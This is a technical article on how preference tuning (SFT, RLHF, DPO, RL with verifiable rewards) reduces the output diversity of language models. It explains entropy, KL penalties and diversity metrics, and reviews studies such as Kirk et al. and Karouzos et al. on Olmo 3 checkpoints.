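# Output diversity loss and mode collapse in preference-tuned language models

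## What preference tuning changes in a language model's output distribution

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and sampling from them. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then train it further on human or AI judgements about which responses are better. This later training, called preference tuning, makes the model far more useful as an assistant, but it also tends to make its outputs more alike. Ten stories from a tuned model will often resemble one another more than ten stories from the same model before tuning. Researchers call this a loss of output diversity or, in its stronger forms, mode collapse.

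A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Every prompt therefore has a distribution over all possible responses, and the response a user sees is one sample from it. One sample reveals little about the rest of the distribution, so someone who asks for a joke once cannot tell whether the model gives that joke one time in a thousand or nine times in ten.

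### From base model to tuned model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a method that earlier work had used for summaries and style and applied it to general instructions. They started from GPT-3, a base model, meaning one that has been trained on a broad range of text and not yet tuned further. A base model continues a document, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages.

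The first stage after that is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example responses to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those responses. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model generates responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO shifts probability towards responses similar to those that scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of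 a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO drops the separate reward model and the sampling loop.

Current pipelines keep these stages but use different inputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the pipeline behind Olmo 3, a family of models with open weights and open training data. The base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. For the "Think" version, SFT used roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples, all generated by two other language models, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used human-written demonstrations. The next stages were DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then reinforcement learning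 on about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks the answer instead of a reward model.

### Entropy, temperature and KL divergence

Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, A to D. A base model gives each of them 25%. After tuning, A has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Entropy measures the difference in spread:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Even odds over four answers give 1.39 nats, or exactly 2 bits, while the 97/1/1/1 distribution gives 0.17 nats, or about a quarter of a bit. Two draws match 25% of the time under even odds and 94% of the time under the 97/1/1/1 distribution. Entropy does not measure quality, so it would be the same if the 97% answer were wrong.

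Sampling temperature changes the spread without retraining. The sampler divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2, the 97/1/1/1 distribution becomes roughly 77/8/8/8. At T = 0.5, answer A gets more than 99.9%, and as T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the top option. This example makes raising the temperature look safer than it is because it contains no bad answers. In a real vocabulary, most tokens are nonsense at any given point, and a high temperature raises their probability too.

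Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric, because the average runs over draws from P. For the two distributions above, it is 1.22 nats with the tuned distribution as P and the even one as Q, and 2.08 nats with the two swapped. If tuning raised A to 100%, the first value would rise only to 1.39 nats, but the second would become infinite, because the even distribution still gives 75% to answers that the tuned model could no longer produce.

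Both directions of the KL divergence occur in the pipeline. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that SFT minimizes the forward divergence, with the training data as P. That direction is "mass-covering" because the loss becomes very large wherever the model gives almost no probability to something in the data. The KL term in reinforcement learning runs in reverse, with the model in training as P. That direction is "mode-seeking" because the penalty for abandoning an answer is small. These labels alone do not establish that SFT preserves variety and reinforcement learning destroys it, since SFT covers only the data it gets, and two million examples from two teachers may themselves be narrow. Lambert also cautions that the usual intuition assumes a distribution with one peak, whereas language models have many.

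### The objective and its reference

RLHF, in its standard form, maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_ref. The reference is usually the SFT model, which is also the starting point for training. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is also meant to maintain diversity and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers.

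How well can it do that job? The reward scores one response at a time, so nothing in the first term registers whether a hundred responses to the same prompt are all alike. Only the KL term does, and it sets a price. With β = 0.1 and an even reference over four answers, moving to 97/1/1/1 costs 0.12 units of reward, and complete collapse onto one answer costs 0.14. If the narrower distribution earns more than that in average reward, the objective favours it. (The exact distribution that maximizes the objective is a matter for a later section.)

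The penalty also depends heavily on what the reference looks like. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes this plain:

−D(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first part of the penalty rewards entropy, and the second rewards answers that the reference already makes likely. If the reference is even over the four answers, the second part is constant, so the penalty only rewards entropy. If the reference is 97/1/1/1, the penalty is zero for staying at 97/1/1/1 and 2.08β for returning to an even distribution. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the reference's spread, whether that spread is broad or narrow.

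DPO aims at the same objective without computing r. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l its loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference, so the reference matters here as well.

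According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence. Later recipes used a small constant, and many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. He lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the systems trained without it, and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 also omits it. For such models, the objective above describes the DPO stage, if there is one, but not the reinforcement learning that follows.

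### What counts as mode collapse

A mode is a peak in a distribution, and mode collapse in a language model is the concentration of its outputs on one or a few of the acceptable responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it similarly, as convergence on narrow styles or meanings even where several responses are valid. Collapse in this sense is a matter of degree. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a stricter sense. It proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. By that standard, a model that gives four answers probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has not collapsed, although it has for a user who asks for ten answers and gets the same one nearly every time.

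The choice of comparison matters because a tuned model can be less varied than its base model and still be varied enough for the task. Karouzos and colleagues compare tuned models with their own base model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the population whose responses it should reproduce. They call the opposite of mode collapse, more variety than that population shows, over-dispersion, and they found both errors in four instruction-tuned models. On survey questions, three of the four repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as much as human respondents did. On programming problems the ratio ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some of the models gave more varied solutions than people.

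The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that classifies images as real or generated, and the generator often ends up producing only a few of the many kinds of image in the training set. In a preference-tuned language model, by contrast, the base model has the variety, and later training takes probability away from most of it. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term to this later loss in both text and images, with "the Midjourney look" as the visual counterpart of chatbot prose.

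Model collapse is distinct from mode collapse and does not involve preferences. It happens when developers train successive generations of models on text from earlier ones, and rare kinds of text drop out of the distribution. Skobelev and colleagues cite research on model collapse as evidence of how easily resampling erases rare modes.

Preference tuning is often meant to narrow a model's outputs. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that matched its training text would assert it in half its answers, so they argue that developers must select the behaviour they want from everything a base model has learned. Narrowing becomes a problem when a task has many good answers. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories by the kind of variation a user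 would find meaningful. A model should give the same answer every time to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", but "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. Repeated requests to roll an imaginary die should produce all six numbers, and a mathematics problem allows different methods but not different results. For riddles, stories and advice on presents, sameness is a defect. Adding variety to every task would also do harm, because a model that varied its account of a historical event could get it wrong.

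### The 2022 post and its correction

The phrase came into wider use for language models through Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a researcher writing as janus posted in November 2022. The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to the question, and it often put more than 99% probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt changed which number was most likely, and that number's probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

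Two further observations suggested that tuning had done more than lower the temperature. When janus edited a reply midway and let the model continue, the new text fitted the edit and then drifted back to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they became incoherent before they moved away from the stock answer. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party.

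The title of janus's post "Mysteries of mode collapse" originally attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. After learning from several sources that the model had not gone through RLHF, janus changed the title and added a correction at the top, but stood by the observations. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, so the best-known early example of "RLHF mode collapse" did not involve RLHF. Comparing the model with davinci is also a poor way to judge the effects of fine-tuning, since text-davinci-002 probably did not descend from davinci.

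A follow-up in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, and did not find the peak at 97. Across four prompts, the base model, davinci, did not consistently have the highest entropy, and it reproduced one of the odd endings that janus had attributed to tuning. This is thin evidence that RLHF is not to blame, as the post more or less acknowledges. It tested only a handful of prompts, and it notes that OpenAI's own GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF. One commenter objected that next-token entropy can miss mode collapse, because stories that all end at a wedding can take many different routes there, with plenty of choice at every word, and their entropy would look normal.

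## How output diversity and entropy are measured

Entropy is easy to compute when a prompt has four possible answers, but open-ended text has too many to enumerate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore either estimate entropy from the model's probabilities or draw a set of responses and score how much they differ.

### Token-level and sequence-level entropy

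Token-level entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position in a response. Researchers can compute it directly at each step and average over positions. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tracked it this way over 50 generation steps for 128 instructions.

Sequence-level entropy applies the same formula to the distribution over whole responses. The sum then runs over every possible response, so researchers have to estimate it from K samples:

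Ĥ = −(1/K) Σ log π(y_k|x)

The estimate is correct on average but can be far off when K is small. Suppose a model gives one response 99% of the time and spreads the last 1% evenly over a million others. The true entropy is 0.19 nats. With K = 16, there is an 85% chance that every sample is the common response, and the estimate is then 0.01 nats.

Sequence-level entropy is the expected sum of the token-level entropies along a response, so it tends to grow with length. Averaging per token removes most of that effect, but it can hide one important choice among hundreds of routine ones, such as the choice of ending in stories that all end at a wedding.

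Neither kind of entropy separates a change of meaning from a change of wording. If every response Y has one meaning M, then

H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y|M)

where the first term is variety of meaning and the second is variety of phrasing. A model that always makes the same point in four equally likely phrasings has an entropy of 1.39 nats, all of it from the second term. A model that makes two different points, each in one fixed phrasing, has only 0.69 nats. Entropy ranks the first model as more varied, although it has only one thing to say.

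Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found that token entropy can disagree with measures taken over many attempts. They had a small model find paths through graphs whose branches contained different kinds of things, such as birds or fruit, and counted the kinds that appeared across 64 attempts. Adding a reward for varied paths to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, clearly raised the count, but average token entropy did not distinguish the models trained with and without the reward. On science questions, they compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The self-distilled models had higher token entropy but solved fewer questions when given 16 attempts at each.

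### Per-input and across-input diversity

The alternative is to score the samples themselves. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew K = 16 outputs for each of N = 500 prompts at temperature 1. If O_i is the set of outputs for prompt i and D is any diversity score for a set, they define

per-input diversity = (1/N) Σ D(O_i)

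across-input diversity = D({first output of O_1, …, first output of O_N})

Per-input diversity is how much a model's outputs vary when the same prompt is repeated, and across-input diversity is how much they vary between prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt, but a different and fitting one to each new prompt, would score zero on per-input diversity and could score high on across-input diversity. A low across-input score can be a sign that the model writes in the same style on every subject.

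### Scores for wording, meaning and logic

The oldest choice for D is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) divided by the total number. Psycholinguists had used the same ratio on children's speech and found that it fell as a child said more, because every extra word adds to the total but only new words add to the count. To correct for this, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of distinct tokens one would expect from random draws. With U distinct tokens, C tokens in total and a vocabulary of size V, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is

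EAD = U / (V[1 − ((V−1)/V)^C])

The term ((V−1)/V)^C is the probability that C uniform draws all miss a given token. Kirk and colleagues average EAD over n-grams of one to five tokens.

The correction is weak for small sets. Sixteen responses of 200 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, and with the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 3,040. The correction therefore shrinks the denominator by only 5%, but real text repeats common words much sooner than uniform draws would, so much of the penalty for length remains in per-input scores. EAD also measures only wording.

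For meaning, researchers use sentence embeddings. An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT turns each output into a vector e, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the score is the mean pairwise cosine distance:

D_emb = 1 − [2 / (K(K−1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

A score of 0 means that all outputs share one direction in the embedding space. Paraphrasing affects this measure less than it affects EAD, but the scale depends on the embedding model. Karouzos and colleagues use all-mpnet-base-v2, while Yun and colleagues use the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so a score of 0.3 may not represent the same diversity in both papers.

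Logical diversity is measured with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier scores every pair of outputs in both directions. Karouzos and colleagues take the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, average it over directions and pairs, and subtract the result from 1. The score is near 0 if the outputs all entail one another, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments. The score can detect a change of stance even when most of the words stay the same, but a high score may reflect either a range of opinions or inconsistency. NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so for longer outputs Kirk and colleagues sample sentences from each output, whereas Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position.

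The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of distinct outputs. It starts from the K × K matrix of pairwise similarities, divides it by K and takes the eigenvalues λ_i, which sum to 1:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and K when all K outputs are completely dissimilar. Two pairs of identical outputs, with no similarity between the pairs, give eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0 and a score of 2. The score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Sixteen paraphrases with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair score about 1.8, although they all have the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues compute the matrix from the same embeddings as D_emb, and they note that agreement between the two measures is therefore not independent confirmation.

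### Counting distinct answers

Suppose someone asks two models four times each for an opinion of a film. The first model replies "It was rather dull", "I found that boring", "Not very exciting, honestly" and "A pretty tedious film". The second replies "It was very dull", "It was very funny", "It was very frightening" and "It was very sad".

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Words in total | 16 | 16 |
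| Distinct words | 16 | 7 |
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Distinct meanings | 1 | 4 |

The first model has a far higher lexical score, and EAD gives the same values to two decimal places. Counting meanings instead reverses the ranking.

*NoveltyBench* (2025) automates this kind of count. It prompts models for random choices, recommendations, opinions or creative writing, and treats two outputs as different only if a user who had seen one would still benefit from the other. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the developers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts ten outputs sampled at temperature 1 into classes, and the Distinct_k score is the number of classes. A second score, cumulative utility, adds up quality ratings from a reward model but gives no credit to outputs that repeat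 an earlier class. It also gives later outputs less weight, using a patience factor of 0.8. Ten varied but useless answers would therefore score high on Distinct_k but low on utility.

Counting distinct classes of answers ignores how often each one appears. Ten outputs split nine to one between two answers get the same count as ten split evenly, but the uneven split has lower entropy. For tasks such as recommending a book, Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o extract one label from each of 1,024 outputs and measured the entropy of the labels. Their formula divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct labels, which would cap the score at 1, but they report values as high as 4.8, so the published figures appear to be entropies without that division.

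On problems with checkable answers, pass@k gives an indirect sign of variety. It is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, and from n samples of which c are correct, the standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

Nicolicioiu and colleagues call the rate at which extra samples solve new problems "functional diversity" and measure it by the slope of the pass@k curve. For example, two models might each solve half of all problems on the first try. If one solves the same half every time, its pass@16 is still 50%, but if the other has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every try, its pass@16 is above 99.9%.

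A steep slope can also come from guessing, so it does not prove that a model has several strategies. Random guessing among four options reaches 99% at k = 16. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used multiple-choice science questions, so part of GRPO's advantage on them could come from varied guesses. Their graph task is better evidence because they counted the routes directly.

### Validation against human judgement

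The most informative test of these metrics predates today's chat models. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, each with different content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. A good metric should distinguish the two kinds of set. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's score and the kind of set for three tasks.

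| | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embedding-based metrics did much better than n-gram metrics, and human raters did better than both. The ranking reversed when Tevet and Berant instead varied a language model's sampling temperature, with distinct-n tracking temperature more closely than the human raters did on all three tasks. They concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form and has less effect on its content.

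Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In pilot studies, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of low-quality responses, so Tevet and Berant asked them to rate quality separately and then ignore it when scoring diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses.

Later papers sometimes overstate what Tevet and Berant showed. Distinct-n did poorly on their content test, and they did not test NLI diversity, which appeared in 2022, but Kirk and colleagues cite their work as showing that distinct n-grams, embedding similarity and NLI diversity all align well with human judgement. EAD also came later, and Liu and colleagues tested it on ten dialogue systems and two datasets. Its linear correlation with human ratings was 0.70 and 0.60, against 0.67 and 0.56 for the original distinct score, a small gain on ten data points. An earlier dialogue study, *Investigating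 Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019), found almost no relation between distinct-n and human ratings, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.02.

More recent validation is incomplete. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) had three people compare datasets and found that their judgments agreed strongly with its own metric, DCScore. Agreement was weaker when outputs began with identical text, because people skipped the shared opening while the metric counted it as similarity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), which studied sentences about everyday situations, replaced most human ratings with a language model's, citing earlier work that found moderate agreement between the two. None of these studies establishes how well the metrics work on the long, formatted answers of current assistants.

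### What else changes the score

Length is the most obvious confound, because RLHF models tend to write longer responses and Kirk and colleagues warn that most diversity metrics vary with length. They found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models, and suspected this was because the metrics were designed for single sentences. Their main diversity results therefore come from summaries, which are short.

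The same sampling settings can also reduce one model's diversity more than another's. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, a model that gives four tokens probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% can produce only the first, whereas one that gives each 25% can produce all four. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the developers of their base model recommend temperature 1. Using the same settings controls the comparison, but it probably understates how varied the base model's output is in normal use.

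The prompt format can also have a large effect on measured diversity. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, with special markers for the system, user and assistant turns. Yun and colleagues ran five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, once with the full template and once with the bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more diverse outputs in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's outputs was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only slightly, and using the plain words "user" and "assistant" also kept it low. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it.

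A base model usually gets a bare prompt and a tuned model a templated one, so comparing their diversity mixes the effect of training with the effect of prompt format. Removing the template from the tuned model can increase variety, but some of the added variety may consist of failed answers. When Yun and colleagues removed it from a small Llama model that they had tuned with the template, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%. But a version tuned without a template reached 44% and was still more diverse than the templated model on eight of the nine tasks, so failed answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference in diversity.

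Incoherent text causes a similar problem for base models. In one of Tevet and Berant's examples, a model at temperature 1.1 ended a story about a fire with "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". That sentence raises a lexical diversity score and probably the embedding distance, but no reader would find it a useful alternative. If tuning removes such sentences, measured diversity falls without any loss to the user.

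When answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues deal with this by computing the embedding distance twice, first over all 16 outputs and then over only the correct ones. If only the first score drops, tuning has removed mistakes, but if both drop, the correct answers have become more alike. For programs, they also compare the structure of working solutions, since two programs can look different and do the same thing. Creative writing has no answer key, so the best available substitute is a quality rating from another model, which may itself favour a narrow style.

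## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage

Kirk and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of training stages. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce the SFT model, and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human choices between summaries. They then trained the SFT model against that reward with PPO, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05, to produce the RLHF model, so the two models differ only in this last step. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the unchanged SFT model at temperature 0.7 and keeps the one with the highest reward.

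RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity, making sixteen summaries of the same post much more alike in both wording (EAD) and meaning (embedding distance). Across-input diversity fell only slightly. Best-of-16 summaries were at least about as varied across inputs as the SFT model's, so the reward model's preferences alone cannot explain this drop. Kirk and colleagues take the drop as evidence that RLHF makes a model write in a similar style whatever the input. NLI diversity hardly differed between the models, so the summaries contradicted and entailed one another about as often as before. Five sizes of OPT, an older model family, showed the same trends. A stronger KL penalty did not restore diversity, as a later section discusses.

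This experiment has no base model, so it measures the diversity that RLHF removes from an SFT model but not what SFT had already removed. The RLHF summaries were also better than the SFT summaries, and the diversity scores do not distinguish a loss of variety from a reduction in mistakes.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models on instruction following, and suspected that their metrics were the cause. The training data may also help explain the result. The SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which had itself gone through RLHF. If those answers were already narrow, RLHF had less variety left to remove.

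*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) later compared SFT with four preference methods (PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO) on similar data, starting from LLaMA 7B. It also found little difference in overall diversity. However, the overall score averages lexical, semantic and logical measures, so a rise in one can offset a fall in another, and the semantic measure did differ between methods.

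The stage that appears to reduce diversity most also depends on how diversity is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) followed a series of models through each step of a controlled pipeline, measuring the diversity of token-level predictions separately from the diversity of finished outputs. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. A stage can concentrate a model's next-token probabilities without reducing the range of things it writes about, or do the reverse.

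Other studies place the loss at different stages because they look at different tasks. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on reasoning problems raised pass@1 while pass@k quickly got worse, and that later reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline. They attribute this to the model settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question. In their review of earlier work, Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that found the steepest loss at DPO for stories, and O'Mahony's work as placing it at the reward step for creative tasks. None of these studies varied the training data while keeping the method the same.

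### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage for three model lines that share one 7-billion-parameter base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks covering summaries, programming, mathematics, instruction following, stories and contested questions of value.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data (about 2.2 million examples) drew on more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

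The table shows how much embedding distance changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lose nearly the same amount of diversity, but at different stages. Think loses almost all of it at SFT, while Instruct also loses a large share at DPO. By this measure, Think keeps slightly more of the base model's diversity than Instruct does, and it does so on 11 of the 15 tasks, although the paper's abstract describes Think as collapsing more overall. In absolute terms, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the Vendi score for 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

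Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct at SFT to their data. Think's two related teachers write similar answers, and a model trained to reproduce them becomes equally narrow. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery, and they did not train a base model on the Instruct data alone. The wider range of sources in that data may have caused the recovery, but retraining a collapsed model on a large new dataset might have restored some diversity anyway. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this.

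Separate evidence suggests that the training data affects how much diversity is lost. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several sources can preserve more of a model's output diversity than fine-tuning on text from fewer sources.

DPO reduced Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4, which the paper attributes to Think having little diversity left to lose. But Think also lost a smaller share of what it had left. Before DPO, Instruct had 62% of the base model's diversity and Think had 38%, so DPO removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining diversity and about a tenth of Think's. This could happen if Think was already near a floor, where the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what the model would write anyway, so DPO has little contrast to learn from. The two lines also used different preference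 pairs, since Instruct's set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. The paper argues that the earlier SFT matters more than these differences in DPO data, but it does not test the two separately.

Reinforcement learning appears to reduce diversity very little in the table. I would be cautious about concluding from these models that it preserves diversity where SFT does not, despite RL-Zero's 93%, partly because the reward came from automatic checks of the answers.

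Kirk and colleagues instead used a reward model fitted to human preferences, so these results do not show what RLHF would have done to the same base model.

RL-Zero also changed the base model little. The base model solves 56% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, on a single attempt. The RL-Zero models solve between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On stories, a judge model preferred RL-Zero's output to the base model's about half the time. A model that behaves much like the base model will keep most of the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning could narrow outputs much more when it had a strong effect. On GSM8K, that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct. The type of reward also mattered. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for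 working code kept 88%.

### Which kinds of variety disappear

The losses varied by task. Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. After SFT, Think had lost 64% on GSM8K but 46% on a harder set of geometry problems, probably because easy problems tend to have one standard solution. By the end of training, 16 answers to a GSM8K problem had a Vendi score of 1.3, so the last 15 added very little diversity.

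On most tasks, variety of wording, measured by EAD, stayed level or rose even as variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied phrasing to express the same content. But part of the rise may come from less repetition within each text. Base models sampled at a low temperature often repeat themselves within a single text, which lowers EAD and could explain the very low score of 0.23. A tuned model that only stopped repeating itself would score higher, even if its phrasing varied no more from one story to the next.

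This pattern also differs from Kirk and colleagues' summaries, where wording and meaning narrowed together. Their comparison began with an SFT model whose lexical diversity was already close to the maximum, so it had little room to rise. On PRISM, Think's answers remained logically diverse, contradicting one another more often than they agreed, even though their embeddings had converged. That may reflect inconsistency rather than a real range of opinions.

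Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers less diverse. They inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each response, which made the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but semantic diversity stayed almost the same after every training stage. Stories became slightly more varied, with a gain of 0.046 in embedding distance against a total loss of 0.34. The loss of diversity therefore does not depend on the model writing out its reasoning each time. The diversity scores cover only final answers, so the test does not show whether the reasoning itself had been varied. It also does not address the chat template, which Yun and colleagues found to have a large effect.

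The sampling temperature of 0.6 affects all of these percentages, because a low temperature reduces the entropy of an uneven distribution more than that of an even one. Suppose a base model gives four answers 25% each and a tuned model gives them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. At temperature 1, the tuned model has 68% of the base model's entropy. At temperature 0.6, the same tuned model has 33%. Real base models are also uneven, so the low temperature reduces their diversity too, and it could make the measured loss either larger or smaller. Think's 62% loss at SFT is therefore a result for these models at these settings.

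### Supervised fine-tuning and its target

SFT also reduces diversity in models other than Olmo 3. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) found that SFT narrowed the outputs of models from several families, including three models that had only been pretrained. The paper proposes that this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. The usual training loss encourages both because it rewards probability only on the response in the dataset, even when other responses would be just as good. Training on a small dataset can therefore make a model assign low probability to good answers.

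SFT can also move diversity in the other direction. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For a distribution P, that chance is

C(P) = Σ P(y)²

and they divide the model's value by the value for the population it should imitate:

R = C(model) / C(target)

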